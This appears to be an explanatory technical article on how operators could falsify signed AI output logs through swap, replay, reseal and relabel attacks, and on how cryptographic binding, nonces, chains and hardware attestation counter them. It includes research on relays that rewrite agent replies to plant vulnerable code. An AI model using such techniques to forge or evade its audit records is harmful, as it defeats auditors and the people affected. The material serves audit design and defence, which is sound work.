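# Swap, Replay, Reseal and Relabel Attacks on Signed AI Output Logs, and How Cryptographic Binding Answers Them

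## What is a signed AI output log, and how could its keeper cheat?

A signed AI output log is a file in which the company that runs an AI system, the *operator*, writes one digitally signed entry, or *record*, for every output the system produces. The signature lets someone who was not present check later that the record was signed with the company's key and has not changed since. The person who checks is the *verifier*, for instance an auditor, a customer or a court-appointed expert. The *reporter* picks records out of the log and presents them to the verifier as evidence. In practice the reporter is usually the operator, so the company being checked also chooses the evidence.

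### Why operators keep such logs

Some logs exist because their keepers expect a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes three situations that call for a record. In the first, a coding agent deletes a production database, and the inquiry must establish which command ran and whether a human approved it. In the second, an instruction hidden in a document steers an agent, step by step, into a harmful action. In the third, two organisations disagree over whether one's agent was authorised to hand a task to the other's. An ordinary debugging log may be enough for the deleted database if the operator cooperates with the inquiry. It is little use in the dispute between organisations, because each can edit its own log and knows that the other can too.

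Auditors usually start from a claim by the operator. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) considers the claim that a person approves every external email an agent sends. Zhao's list of what would settle it includes a named policy, a period, the relevant records and the writer of each record, since trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Zhao also separates the integrity of a log (nobody altered the entries) from its completeness (every event has an entry). Signatures and hash chains protect existing entries but cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

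The EU AI Act also requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor the system in use (European Commission, *Article 12*). Companies that supply these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The same minimum applies to companies that use them, while regulated financial institutions file the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires (European Commission, *Article 26*).

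The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Drafts from early 2026 still give the old date. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), Annex III covers credit assessment, so the December 2027 date applies to an AI system that judges loan applications. A private company's system already in service by then is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly.

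Article 12 does not mention signatures, hashes or copies held by outside parties. An editable text file would seem to meet its wording, though the Act's separate cybersecurity duty may require more. The cryptography comes from operators and from the engineers who propose log formats.

### The cryptography in brief

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of data. The hash function SHA-256, for example, takes an input of any length and returns 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the input gives an unrelated hash, and finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible in practice. An operator can therefore put the hash of a long or confidential text into a record, and anyone who later holds the text can hash it again and compare the two hashes. Two computers may write the same data with different spacing or field order, and because hash functions work on bytes, the hashes will then differ. Log formats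 avoid this by fixing one canonical way to write a record before hashing.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches exactly that message. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message. It also provides *non-repudiation*, meaning the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. It does not show that the message is true or that it was signed at the time written in it.

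A *nonce* is a fresh random value that someone requesting a new answer picks and sends with the request. If the signed reply contains the nonce, it must have been signed after the request, because nobody could have guessed the value earlier. A nonce picked by the operator doesn't prove this, because the operator could have picked it long before the request.

In a *hash chain*, every record contains the hash of the one before it. In *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format for AI agents, Sharif (2026) has the verifier start at the first record, hash each record in turn, and compare the result with the value stored in the next. If someone edits only record 41, its hash no longer matches the value stored in record 42. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's earlier work on time-stamping and to Schneier and Kelsey's on logs kept on an untrusted machine. But a chain shows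 only that its records are consistent with one another, and a forger who can rewrite the file can make a new set that is equally consistent. Some systems therefore deposit a hash with outsiders, and the larger designs do this through a ledger built on a Merkle tree (a tree of hashes) that independent witnesses co-sign.

A *trusted execution environment* is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Intel's TDX are two examples. An *attestation* is a signed statement about what code ran or what it produced. A hardware attestation contains hashes of the software in the isolated area, and its signature can be traced back to the hardware's maker. A verifier can use it to check that a signing key belongs to one known program, which keeps the key out of the operator's control as long as the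 hardware is sound.

### One record, field by field

Suppose the system has just answered its i-th request. A record that ties the answer down has seven fields, a hash over all of them and a signature over the hash:

```
record i = ( i, H(request), H(response), H(model files),
             nonce, time, h(i-1) )
h(i)     = H(record i)
s(i)     = Sign( private key, h(i) )
```

The position i gives the record's place in the log, so a verifier can spot a missing number. The request hash and the response hash tie the record to one question and one answer without storing either text. The model hash is a fingerprint of the model's files, which a verifier can compare with the fingerprint of the audited model. The nonce comes from whoever wants proof that the answer is new. The time is a weak field because it comes from the operator's own clock, and a dishonest operator can write any time it likes.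 The last field, h(i−1), is the hash of the previous record, which links the records into a chain.

Because h(i) depends on every field, one signature covers all seven. This property, called *binding*, means that nobody can change or exchange a single field and keep the signature valid. If the operator signed the request hash and the response hash separately, both signatures would stay valid however it paired them, and it could show a question from March with an answer from June. Formats differ on what the chain covers. Here the signature sits outside the record, but in Sharif's audit-trail format the hash in the next record also covers the previous record's signature, so even re-signing unchanged contents would break the chain.

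*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a close counterpart, a *receipt*, which is a signed record that a verifier can check without the log. A program inside a trusted execution environment signs one for each request it answers. The document is an Internet-Draft dated 5 July 2026, which one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols. It has no standing as a standard. Each receipt has sixteen required fields and two optional ones, and most of the seven fields above have a counterpart among them.

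| Seven-field record | AIR field | What a verifier can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| position | `sequence_number` | nothing |
| request hash | `request_hash` | the request, if the verifier holds it |
| response hash | `response_hash` | the response, if the verifier holds it |
| model hash | `model_hash`, plus the optional `model_hash_scheme` (how the program computed it) | a known-good hash of the model |
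| nonce | `eat_nonce` (optional) | the nonce, but only for the party that supplied it |
| time | `iat` | nothing; it comes from the program's own clock |
| previous hash | none | – |
| none | `cti`, a unique receipt number | receipt numbers already seen |
| none | `attestation_doc_hash`, `enclave_measurements` | the hardware's attestation, after the verifier has validated it |
| none | `iss` (issuer), `model_id`, `model_version`, `policy_version` | nothing; the operator assigns these names |
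| none | `execution_time_ms`, `memory_peak_mb`, `security_mode` | nothing |
| none | `eat_profile`, the format's identifier | a fixed text |

The difference that matters most for cheating is that AIR receipts don't include a previous hash. Tsyrulnikov mentions that a future version could add a hash of the prior receipt, but for now the receipts are not linked to one another. The sequence number doesn't solve this, because it restarts whenever the program restarts, and a compromised program can write any number. Even an unbroken run of numbers doesn't prove that the operator handed over every receipt. AIR does have two fields, missing from the seven-field record, that lead to a hardware attestation and so give some reason to believe that a particular program did the signing.

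Hashing a text doesn't keep it secret when only a few texts are possible. An outsider can hash every candidate and look for a match, as Tsyrulnikov points out, so a logged reply of just "refused" is easy to discover. Mixing a secret random value into each hash prevents this, but a verifier then needs that value as well as the text.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a similar list for each output: output hash, request hash, a hash of the model's weights, nonce, time, sequence number and several identifiers. It too lacks a previous hash, because Sharif's audit-trail format does the chaining. Sharif observes that a signed request hash stops the operator from denying that it gave this output for this input, and stops the customer from claiming to have asked something else.

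### Four ways to cheat with the lender's log

A hypothetical lender uses an AI assistant to answer loan applications, and the assistant's log holds 60 records in the seven-field form. The lender keeps the log, owns the private key and chooses what to show others. In March the assistant approves an applicant, and that answer is record 17. In June the same person submits an identical application, and the assistant's answer, record 41, is a refusal. The applicant complains. An auditor, who has the lender's public key but saw neither answer being given, asks what the assistant answered in June.

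No standard defines terms for what the lender might do next, so swap, replay, reseal and relabel are working labels. The literature has its own names for each.

In a *swap*, the lender hands over record 41 with its real signature but shows a milder text beside it, such as a request for further documents. The log is intact, and only the pairing of text and signature is false. Pairing the signature with the wrong request would also be a swap. A common name for this attack is "output substitution". Sharif's lifecycle draft describes "output tampering", in which an intermediary alters the output on its way to the customer. *VRMaaS* (2026), which tests a verifiable service for scoring model outputs, treats a wrong response digest (hash) and a wrong request identifier as separate attacks.

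In a *replay*, the lender offers record 17, complete with its approval, as the answer to the June application. Everything in the record is genuine, but it belongs to another event. The text matches the response hash, the signature matches the record, and the request hash is also correct because the applicant sent the same words twice. Sharif calls this "output replay" and *VRMaaS* calls it "stale artifact replay". In *AEX*, a scheme by which a model service signs its replies, Guan (2026) warns of an adversary who attaches "stale or unrelated attestations", which covers both replay and swap.

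A *reseal* changes the log itself. The lender puts the hash of the milder text into record 41, computes a new h(41), writes that into record 42, computes h(42), and continues through record 60, signing each record again. A computer can produce the twenty hashes and twenty signatures in a fraction of a second, and the result passes every check that needs only the log and the public key. This is also called "re-signing". *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for AI agents, calls a rewrite of the whole table by someone with full access a "privileged rewrite". *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening layer, describes how an adversary who controls the log can rewrite it from a chosen point and recompute the chain.

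To *relabel* is to credit an output to a model or author that did not produce it. For example, the lender says that the audited model wrote record 41 when a cheaper one did. The text is genuine, and the record may not have changed since June. Most researchers call this "model substitution", the term in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025); Sharif writes of "model impersonation" and "silent substitution". Tsyrulnikov's "key substitution attack" is also a form of relabeling. An attacker steals the signing key from the protected program, signs receipts elsewhere, and points them to an attestation unrelated to that key, so the credit goes to a program and a machine that did not do the work.

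The lender's method determines how a borderline case is classified. If a lender edits the model hash in record 41 and signs the record again, that is a reseal, even though the aim is to credit another model. If it shows record 41's signature beside the approval text from record 17, that is a swap, even though the text is old and genuine. An attack is a replay only if the lender presents a whole record unchanged. A relabel covers a model credit that was wrong from the moment the software wrote the record, or one that the lender adds by word of mouth because the record has no model hash.

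### Whom the verifier has to distrust

In the textbook use of a signature, an honest sender signs a message so that an honest recipient can tell if a stranger altered it on the way. In the lender's case, the sender has the motive to cheat. Guan writes that if the issuer of a signature is malicious, a valid attestation proves only that this issuer signed. Tsyrulnikov likewise says that AIR does not protect against an untrusted signer.

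Swap and replay attacks do not require the private key, so a reseller or a disgruntled employee with a copy of the log could attempt either. Resealing a signed log requires the key, while resealing a log that has a chain but no signatures requires only permission to write to the file. To relabel, the cheat must control either what the signing program writes or the model behind it. Signatures alone therefore stop an outsider from resealing the log, but they only add twenty signings to the work if the lender reseals it.

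The operator has the strongest motives to cheat, including avoiding liability. Bindschaedler and colleagues design for an operator that an attacker has compromised, or that has its own incentive to "rewrite history". In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) objects to the whole arrangement because the party writing the log is also the party whose conduct it records. Figuera would have the outside services that an AI agent calls sign the receipts instead. That suits an agent that sends payments or books flights, but it helps the lender less, because its assistant may call no outside service when it refuses a loan.

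The other motive is money, and it often belongs to the model provider whose service the lender rents. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assumes a provider that controls the whole serving system and wants to cut its costs without detection. The provider may run a compressed version of the promised model, a cheaper model, or a changing mixture. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* gives the example of replacing Llama-3.1-405B with the smaller Llama-3.1-70B. *API-TAIL* (2026) models a provider that substitutes at random in a fraction of requests. It notes that a small fraction is both the hardest case to detect and the one that makes economic sense, since it saves money while most answers stay genuine. A lender with such a provider would relabel record 41 without knowing it.

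Something like this does happen. Guan cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. Seventeen of these services appeared in 187 research papers, and nearly 46% of the endpoints the auditors examined failed a check of the model's identity. A failed check doesn't prove fraud, and because these services are unofficial, the figure is weak evidence about large vendors.

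The customer might also cheat. The applicant could produce a doctored approval or claim to have submitted different figures, and a signed record that binds request to response protects the lender against both. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider an intruder who takes over the machine at some moment and then tries to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different versions of the log to different people, which is called *equivocation*. They claim protection only for entries from before the break-in, because whoever controls the machine can write false new entries. As Figuera notes, an AI agent that writes its own log is in much the same position as the intruder if it has been hijacked by a hidden instruction.

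The last party is the verifier, whom all these designs assume to be honest. The auditor depends on what the lender hands over, including the tools for checking it. In its current release, *BioFirewall* puts the log and the program that checks it under the same administrator, so its chain catches accidents and unprivileged tampering but misses a rewrite by the administrator. An auditor who clicks a "verify" button on the lender's own website has the same problem. The public key is also unreliable if it arrives in the same package as the records, because the lender could have generated a new key pair that morning and signed all 60 records with it.

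## Can one output be swapped for another under a genuine signature?

Suppose each signature in the lender's log covered only the hash of the response. In June the applicant reported an income of 52,000, asked for a loan of 10,000, and was refused. The lender shows the auditor that refusal with its real signature, along with an application that gives the income as 25,000. The auditor hashes the refusal and finds that the signature is valid. That check doesn't cover the application, so the lender could have put any text there.

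Signing the request separately doesn't help much. The lender can no longer invent an application, but the log now holds 60 signed requests and 60 signed responses, and all 3,600 possible pairs verify, though only 60 of those exchanges happened. To justify the refusal, the lender only has to find a weak application among the other 59 that contains no name.

```
response only:  s  = Sign( key, H(response) )
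separately:     s1 = Sign( key, H(request) )
                s2 = Sign( key, H(response) )
together:       s  = Sign( key, H( H(request), H(response) ) )
```

With the last form, the auditor hashes the application and the refusal separately, hashes the two results together in the fixed order, and checks the signature against this joint hash. If the lender substitutes the weaker application, the application's hash and the joint hash both change, so the signature check fails. The lender holds the key, so it could still sign the false pair afresh, but that is a reseal and needs other defences.

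The check is reliable only if the auditor gets the application from the applicant. If the lender supplies both the application and the output, the auditor learns only that the lender has found a matching pair, which may belong to someone else. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for model services whose results outsiders can re-run, also has the client sign the request before sending it. The operator's receipt then commits to the hashes of both the request and the output. The operator cannot make up a request and pass it off as the client's, because it cannot forge the client's signature.

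*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, binds the pair less tightly. Its signed receipt contains a request hash and an outcome, but no response hash. The outcome records whether the issuer blocked the request or let it through to the model provider, which suits a company that wants to show that its filter is operating. For record 41, the receipt would read "ALLOWED" because the application reached the model, and the lender could show an approval in place of the refusal without invalidating the signature.

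*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), another individual draft, splits the exchange into two signed records. One holds the hash of the prompt, and the other holds the outcome and points back to the first by an identifier. This works as long as each identifier belongs to only one request, which a verifier who sees the whole set of records can check. The gap is that the output hash is optional in the record type for successful generation. The lender's rejection letter would fall under that type because the assistant produced content, whereas the draft's refusal record is for a system that declines to produce any.

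### When two texts count as the same

A canonical way of writing a record helps only if every program follows it byte for byte. Most model services exchange JSON, a text format of named fields, and Chueayen lists the places where JSON libraries disagree. Some write 1.0 where others write 1, or write "é" as an escape code instead of a letter. Libraries also differ in how they write the exponents that very large and very small numbers need, so Chueayen has the issuer round such values before signing. These differences make an honest record look forged, and they let a dishonest lender blame a real mismatch on formatting.

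Duplicate field names are worse. If an application contains `income` twice, once as 52,000 and once as 25,000, one program reads the first value and another reads the last. The signature is valid for both readings because the bytes are identical. Chueayen requires verifiers to reject any receipt with duplicate field names.

A signature can also leave unclear where the prompt ends and the output begins. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* documents the check for a live service, where the signed message is a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined with no separators. The documentation's example is `1gpt-oss-120b-f16HelloWorldAI response here`, which has no marker between prompt and output. If the lender's request were "State the decision:" and the answer "Do not approve the loan.", the same signature would also verify for a request ending in "Do not " and the answer "approve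 the loan.", though that request would look odd. The service joins all the messages in a request the same way, so the signature also can't show whether a sentence came from the operator's standing instructions or from the customer.

A user who kept the original request, as the documentation tells users to do, would catch this, but an auditor who relies on the lender's copy would not. Hashing each part first removes the problem, because hashes have a fixed length and the boundary always falls in the same place. An older receipt format from Phala, a company that runs models inside trusted execution environments, does this by signing the request hash and the response hash with a colon between them.

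Exact hashing is also awkward for ordinary people, who tend to keep screenshots. *aiAuthZ* tests signed files under eight kinds of handling, including JPEG compression, resizing, cropping and taking a screenshot. An ordinary signature kept beside the file verified only on the untouched copy. An applicant with a picture of the refusal would have to recover the exact text before anyone could hash it.

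### What the applicant sent and what the model read

The model almost never reads exactly what the customer typed, because the lender's software adds instructions and perhaps a credit policy or data from its own files. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges in the AIR draft that the program inside the protected environment decides what counts as the request, and that the bytes it hashes may differ from those the model consumed. The two hashes also do not prove that the response is the model's output for that input. A program could hash the application, ask the model something else, and sign the application's hash together with the hash of the model's answer.

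One remedy is to hash every stage. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system in which a model scores grant proposals under confidential instructions. It keeps four hashes:

- the proposal as the applicant submitted it
- the standardised version
- the full model input, made up of instructions, scoring rubric and standardised proposal
- the model's evaluation

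A program in a trusted execution environment computes the last two and signs all four together, along with measurements of its own software. An applicant can check the first hash alone. An auditor with access to the confidential instructions can rebuild the full input and check the third. In the lender's case, this would let the applicant confirm that the log refers to the right application and let a regulator confirm which credit policy the assistant was given.

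### AEX, step by step

Guan's AEX, published in March 2026, addresses the harder case where several companies sit between the customer and the model, and some of them have good reasons to change the text. A gateway may fill in default settings, add safety instructions or strip account numbers from a reply. The signature would be useless in practice if every such change counted as tampering, but a dishonest gateway could rewrite the text freely if changes were ignored.

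The client adds an `attestation` field to its request. The client can include a nonce and mark the signature as required, in which case a service that can't sign should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

The client also chooses how much of the request the signature binds. In `full` mode it binds everything except the attestation field itself. In `top_level_exclude` mode it leaves out fields the client names, such as a tracking number that a gateway adds. In `top_level_include` mode it binds only the fields on the client's list and records which of them were absent, so if the lender lists `tools` and sends none, a gateway cannot add one undetected. Fields off the list are unprotected in this mode. A lender that listed only the messages would get no warning if a gateway changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

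The service then hashes the chosen fields, the mode and the nonce in canonical form, and hashes the reply separately. The input to each hash begins with a fixed label identifying the kind of object it covers, so nobody can present the hash of a reply as the hash of a request. One signature covers both hashes.

To verify a reply, the client recomputes the first hash from its own copy of the request and the second from the reply it received, then checks the signature and compares these hashes with the signed ones. It must also decide beforehand which signers to trust. Guan warns that finding a signer's public key at the signer's own web address is no reason to trust the signer.

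A gateway that changes a request signs what Guan calls a transform receipt, which records the request's hash before and after the change, the gateway's identity, and the rule it applied. If a second gateway changes the request again, its receipt must start from the hash that ended the first. The verifier follows the receipts from the hash of what the client sent to the hash of what the service says it executed. Every receipt must use the client's original binding mode and nonce, so no gateway can switch to a looser rule partway through.

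Replies work the same way. The model service signs the original, and a gateway that blanks out account numbers signs a receipt linking the original to the redacted version. The verifier doesn't need to see the original. The receipt identifies the party that changed the reply, and the verifier has to decide whether to trust that party. Guan says that an accepted change may still be incorrect, unreasonable or larger than necessary. A gateway on the client's trusted list could turn an approval into a refusal and sign a receipt for the change, and the altered reply would still pass verification.

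### Answers that stop early

Model services often send a reply in pieces as the model writes it. Signing every piece separately would let someone drop or reorder pieces, so AEX chains them:

```
chain(0) = H( label, request hash, executed-request hash )
chain(i) = H( chain(i-1), H( label, i, piece i ) )
```

The starting value comes from the request, which ties the whole stream to it. Each piece of the stream enters the calculation with its position, so a missing, extra or displaced piece changes the final value. The service signs that final value.

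Cutting a stream short is the easiest way to change its meaning. Suppose the assistant's reply arrives in two pieces, "We can approve this loan" and "only if a guarantor signs". Someone who stops the stream after the first piece has turned a condition into a promise. AEX allows the service to sign checkpoints along the way, and Guan defines separate verdicts for what can go wrong:

| What the verifier received | Verdict in AEX |
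|---|---|
| both pieces and a matching closing signature | `verified_complete` |
| the first piece with a valid checkpoint, stream still open | `verified_prefix` |
| the first piece with a valid checkpoint, then no closing signature | `truncated_after_verified_prefix` |
| the first piece, no valid checkpoint, stream ended | `truncated_without_terminal` |
| both pieces, one of them altered | `tampered` |

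A verifier can use checkpoints only if nobody has rewritten the stream. Once a gateway has changed or repackaged the reply, a checkpoint on the original can't reliably verify the new version, so the verifier must wait for the stream to end.

In the operating service described in Phala's *Verify signature*, the response hash covers the complete stream in order, including the framing around each piece. According to NanoGPT's *TEE verification*, a guide for customers of a model reseller, a stream that breaks off usually has no receipt, and any receipt it does have won't match the bytes that arrived. The guide also recommends fetching receipts immediately, because in NanoGPT's tests RedPill, which stores them, had deleted them within a day. An applicant who complained a month later would need somebody to have saved the receipt.

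These measures catch an interruption in transit, but not a service that stops the model early to save money and signs the partial answer as complete. *Sable* (2026), a method for proving mathematically that a given model produced a given output, addresses this by including the stopping rule in what the server must prove. The rule fixes the maximum length and the tokens that end an answer. Without it, any prefix of a valid answer would also count as valid. A signature scheme has no equivalent because the signer vouches only for the text it sent.

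Guan's evidence that AEX works is modest. A prototype passed all 60 of its automated tests, which included mismatched requests, altered replies and cut-off streams. Over 100 measured runs, the median time to verify ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. Everything ran on one machine, with a simulator in place of a language model, so the timings show little more than that the cryptography is fast. There is no independent implementation yet.

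According to Guan, a valid AEX signature doesn't show that the answer is true, which model weights or hardware produced it, or that the service added no hidden prompt or retrieved text. In the lender's case, the protection also depends on who signs. If the model provider signs, the lender can't alter the reply, as it could if it held the signing key. But the signature binds the reply to the request the lender sent. The lender could type in an income of 25,000 itself and get a genuinely signed refusal of a request the applicant never made. Only a comparison with the applicant's own copy would expose this.

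### Changes between the provider and an agent

The danger from intermediaries is best documented for software agents. Many agents let users send traffic through a relay, an outside service that forwards requests to model providers, often at a lower price. The relay must decrypt each message to forward it, so it can read everything, and nothing in the usual set-up stops it from changing a reply. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of 25 popular agent applications where a custom connection made sense allowed one. It also cites an earlier survey of 428 relays on sale, nine of which injected code into replies.

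For their own tests, they ran a widely used relay program on an isolated system, with five models from different companies. After a model finished a reply, they altered only the part that an agent executes. In repairs to Django, a web framework, the code failed a hidden security check in 69.0% of the altered runs, compared with 10.5% of the unaltered ones. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the ordinary tests contained the planted weakness. These figures come from single runs, and the hidden check only approximates real-world security, but the gap is too wide for either limitation to explain.

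Detectors that read the content did badly. The best of them caught 30% of the altered programming exercises and 9% of the altered Django repairs at a 5% false alarm rate. A rule-based policy filter caught none. A statistical test of whether the replies still came from the same model flagged 54.2% of the altered runs. The altered text was valid, plausible code, so detectors that look for suspicious content had little to flag. Where the text came from is a separate question that only the provider can answer.

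In the defence that Luo and colleagues call sign-c, the provider's side signs together the session, the turn within it, a hash of the request, and a hash of the actions in the reply. A small program beside the agent rebuilds these values and blocks any action that doesn't match. The program gets the provider's key in advance by a route the relay doesn't control, so if the relay strips the signature, the check visibly fails.

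Relays make harmless changes to field order and spacing, and a signature over the raw reply rejected such traffic. Encrypting the whole message hid the model's name, which the relay needs to forward it. Sign-c therefore hashes only the actions, in order, with their arguments, and the reason the model stopped. It rejected all 353 altered exercises and all 58 altered Django repairs, but none of 694 clean replies from a separate agent benchmark. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the nearly 18 seconds the model took to answer.

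Agents lost some work under attack because the defence refused some of their actions. On that benchmark they completed 80.9% of users' tasks with the defence on, compared with 87.2% when there was no attack. The clean-traffic result covers only reordered fields and changed spacing. Luo and colleagues did not test replies that a relay had reassembled from a stream or translated between providers' formats. They also ran the signing program themselves, so the study shows what a provider could do with little overhead, but no provider does it yet.

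Sign-c would do little for the loan applicant because it leaves ordinary prose, such as a refusal letter, unsigned. The signature would cover the decision only if the lender made its assistant return it as a structured action, such as `decide(application, "refuse")`. AEX covers prose as well, but it requires every gateway that repackages a reply to sign a receipt, and legitimate traffic will fail verification if even one gateway doesn't.

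### Putting the answer's hash into a hardware quote

All the schemes so far rely on a signing key that some company's software controls. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) ties an agent's recorded outcome to a signature from a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that keeps running hashes of the software a computer has loaded. On request, the TPM issues a *quote*, a signed report of those hashes that can include a little data chosen by the requester. Sokolov uses that space for a hash of the agent's outcome and a nonce from the verifier. If anyone later changes the outcome, it no longer matches the quote. Sokolov notes that the technique is old and that Intel's earlier SGX hardware also supports it.

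Sokolov ran the experiment on one workstation, with a software emulator in place of the chip. Sokolov loaded four registers to imitate a computer starting up, one of them holding a stand-in for the model's hash, and built an artificial record of an agent's action. The unaltered record verified with a fresh nonce. Changing the model stand-in produced a mismatch, and an old quote failed against a new nonce. To test a swap, Sokolov presented a forged outcome with the genuine quote from the first run, and the standard checking tool rejected the combination.

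The test ran each case once, on an emulator with an artificial record, so it shows that the steps fit together but not much about how a real deployment would hold up. Sokolov acknowledges this and adds that the checking program was a minimal substitute for a full verifier. The binding holds even when the model's answers vary randomly from run to run, because it fixes the recorded outcome and doesn't depend on anyone reproducing it.

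Two gaps remain for a case like the lender's. First, the quote covers the outcome and the nonce but has no separate request hash, so unless the auditor keeps track of which nonce went with which application, someone could pair the outcome with a different application. Second, the chip signs whatever hash the software gives it. If the model refuses an application but the lender's program records an approval before requesting the quote, the approval gets a genuine hardware signature. The same quote lists software hashes, but these protect the auditor only if someone has examined the software and knows what its hash should be.

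## Can a genuine signed output be passed off as a new one?

In a replay, the lender gives the auditor record 17, the March approval, as the answer to the June application. The record is unchanged and the two applications have the same wording, so every hash and signature check passes, whenever the auditor runs it.

A signature alone does not prove *freshness*, meaning that the signer made the record for the event in question and not for an earlier one. *Modelstamp* (2026), a proposed check on machine-learning files before a program loads them, treats freshness as a separate property. An old file with its old hash and authentication code still passes the check, so preventing replay also requires something like a timestamp from a trusted authority or a history that nobody can rewrite.

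Apart from the answer, record 17 differs from a real June record in its position, nonce, time and previous hash. Any of these could expose the replay if the auditor has something independent to compare it with. An auditor with the whole log can more simply search for the request hash, which appears in both record 17 and record 41. The lender would therefore rather show a single record, and unchained AIR receipts would suit that purpose.

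### A nonce from the party that checks

If the applicant's software sends a nonce with the June application and checks for it in the signed record, record 17 fails the check because it contains a different nonce or none. Guan notes that without a nonce in AEX, identical requests always give the same hash, so a signed reply from March would verify against the June application.

The lender must not be able to guess the nonce. If it were a four-digit number, the lender could sign 10,000 approvals in advance, one for each number, and pick out the matching one in June. AIR therefore requires at least 64 bits of randomness. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposed way for providers to prove mathematically which model produced a reply, specifies at least 128.

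The verifier must also use each nonce only once. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for attesting client software, requires formally that the verifier accept evidence only if it issued the nonce itself, and that it never accept evidence for the same nonce twice. An attacker can still resend an old message, but the verifier won't accept it.

Most of the work falls on the customer, who needs software that generates and checks nonces. Guan leaves the nonce optional so that existing clients keep working, and adds that it helps against replay only when the verifier also enforces a time limit or some other policy. The AIR draft also makes the nonce optional and doesn't define how it reaches the signing program. Tsyrulnikov's own gateway reads it from an extra header in the web request. A loan applicant is unlikely to set that header. If the lender's web page generated the nonce in the applicant's browser,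 the lender's code would be choosing it.

A nonce that the lender chooses doesn't show that the approval is new, since the nonce could also date from March. Tsyrulnikov tells implementers to keep such values out of the nonce field. Thomson (2025) raised the same problem in a web-standards review, about signatures made by a chip in the user's device. These chips generally have no clock, so someone who briefly controlled one could sign messages for later use, unless each message had to contain fresh randomness from the server.

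Even a properly chosen nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The lender's program could fetch the March approval from a cache and sign it again in June with the applicant's new nonce. Song lists this among the ways a provider can save money, since a cached answer to an identical or similar request costs almost nothing to send. An ordinary signature doesn't prove how the response was computed, so Song's design also requires the provider to prove that a computation with the committed model produced this response to this request. The client's nonce is part of the statement the provider proves.

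### Identifiers, time windows and sequence numbers

AIR gives every receipt a 16-byte identifier, normally random. Tsyrulnikov recommends that verifiers keep a list of the identifiers they have seen and reject any repeat. A million identifiers take up only 16 megabytes. An auditor who saw record 17 in March would catch the repeat, but one who starts in September has an empty list and would accept it. Several auditors would have to share one list, or the lender could use the same receipt once with each.

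Rejecting every repeat also suits a payment system better than an audit. The applicant and the lender may both submit the same genuine receipt, so the auditor mainly needs to know whether anyone has offered one receipt as evidence of two events. A dishonest signing program can also sign one answer twice under two identifiers, because the verifier only assumes that identifiers are unique.

With a time window, the verifier accepts a record only if

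```
now - max_age  <=  time in the record  <=  now + clock_skew
```

The last term allows for clocks that run slightly fast. With a maximum age of one hour, record 17 is about three months too old. A replay within the hour still passes, and Tsyrulnikov describes what a time window provides as "recentness, not freshness". The test also relies on the time in the record. In Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the isolated program gets its time from the host machine, with no independent source. A lender that planned ahead could set its clock forward in March and sign an approval dated June.

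An auditor who comes months later has to compare the time in the record with the date of the disputed event, because by then even honest records would fail the test as written. The auditor needs that date from someone other than the lender, and the applicant's dated submission email would do. It would expose record 17, because the time in that record is in March.

Sequence numbers are weaker still. Tsyrulnikov forbids verifiers to treat AIR's number by itself as a sign of freshness or replay, and lets a company concerned about privacy write the same number into every receipt. Song rejects counters because a customer who sees the number rise between two requests learns how many requests other customers sent. A record's position in the lender's own log is more useful, because the chain fixes record 17 between records 16 and 18. But it shows only the order of the records, and only to an auditor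 who can see the neighbouring ones.

In AIR, before concluding that a particular attested program produced the answer, a verifier must either require its own nonce or check a list of identifiers it has already seen. If it does neither, it should warn that the clock is the only protection against replay. When the hardware attestation also contains a session nonce, the two nonces must match. These requirements apply to the verifier, so a receipt without a nonce is still well-formed.

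### Tying the answer to a session or task

Record 17 fits the June application only because the applicant used the same words twice. If each application contained its own case number, the request hashes would differ, and a check against the applicant's copy would expose the replay. Adding the number takes almost no effort. A lender that assigns numbers in order could predict a June number in March, but it would have to plan the fraud before the second application existed.

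Conversations need more, because a reply depends on what came before it. Song links the turns with an anchor, which in simplified form is

```
anchor(i) = H( model, session, i, anchor(i-1), H(request i),
               H(reply i), H(hidden history i), random value )
```

The proof for the next turn must open the previous anchor and check the session, the turn number and the history, so a provider can't present the reply from turn 2 as the reply to turn 5. But the client must keep the latest anchor to detect whether the provider has gone back to an earlier turn or split the conversation into two versions.

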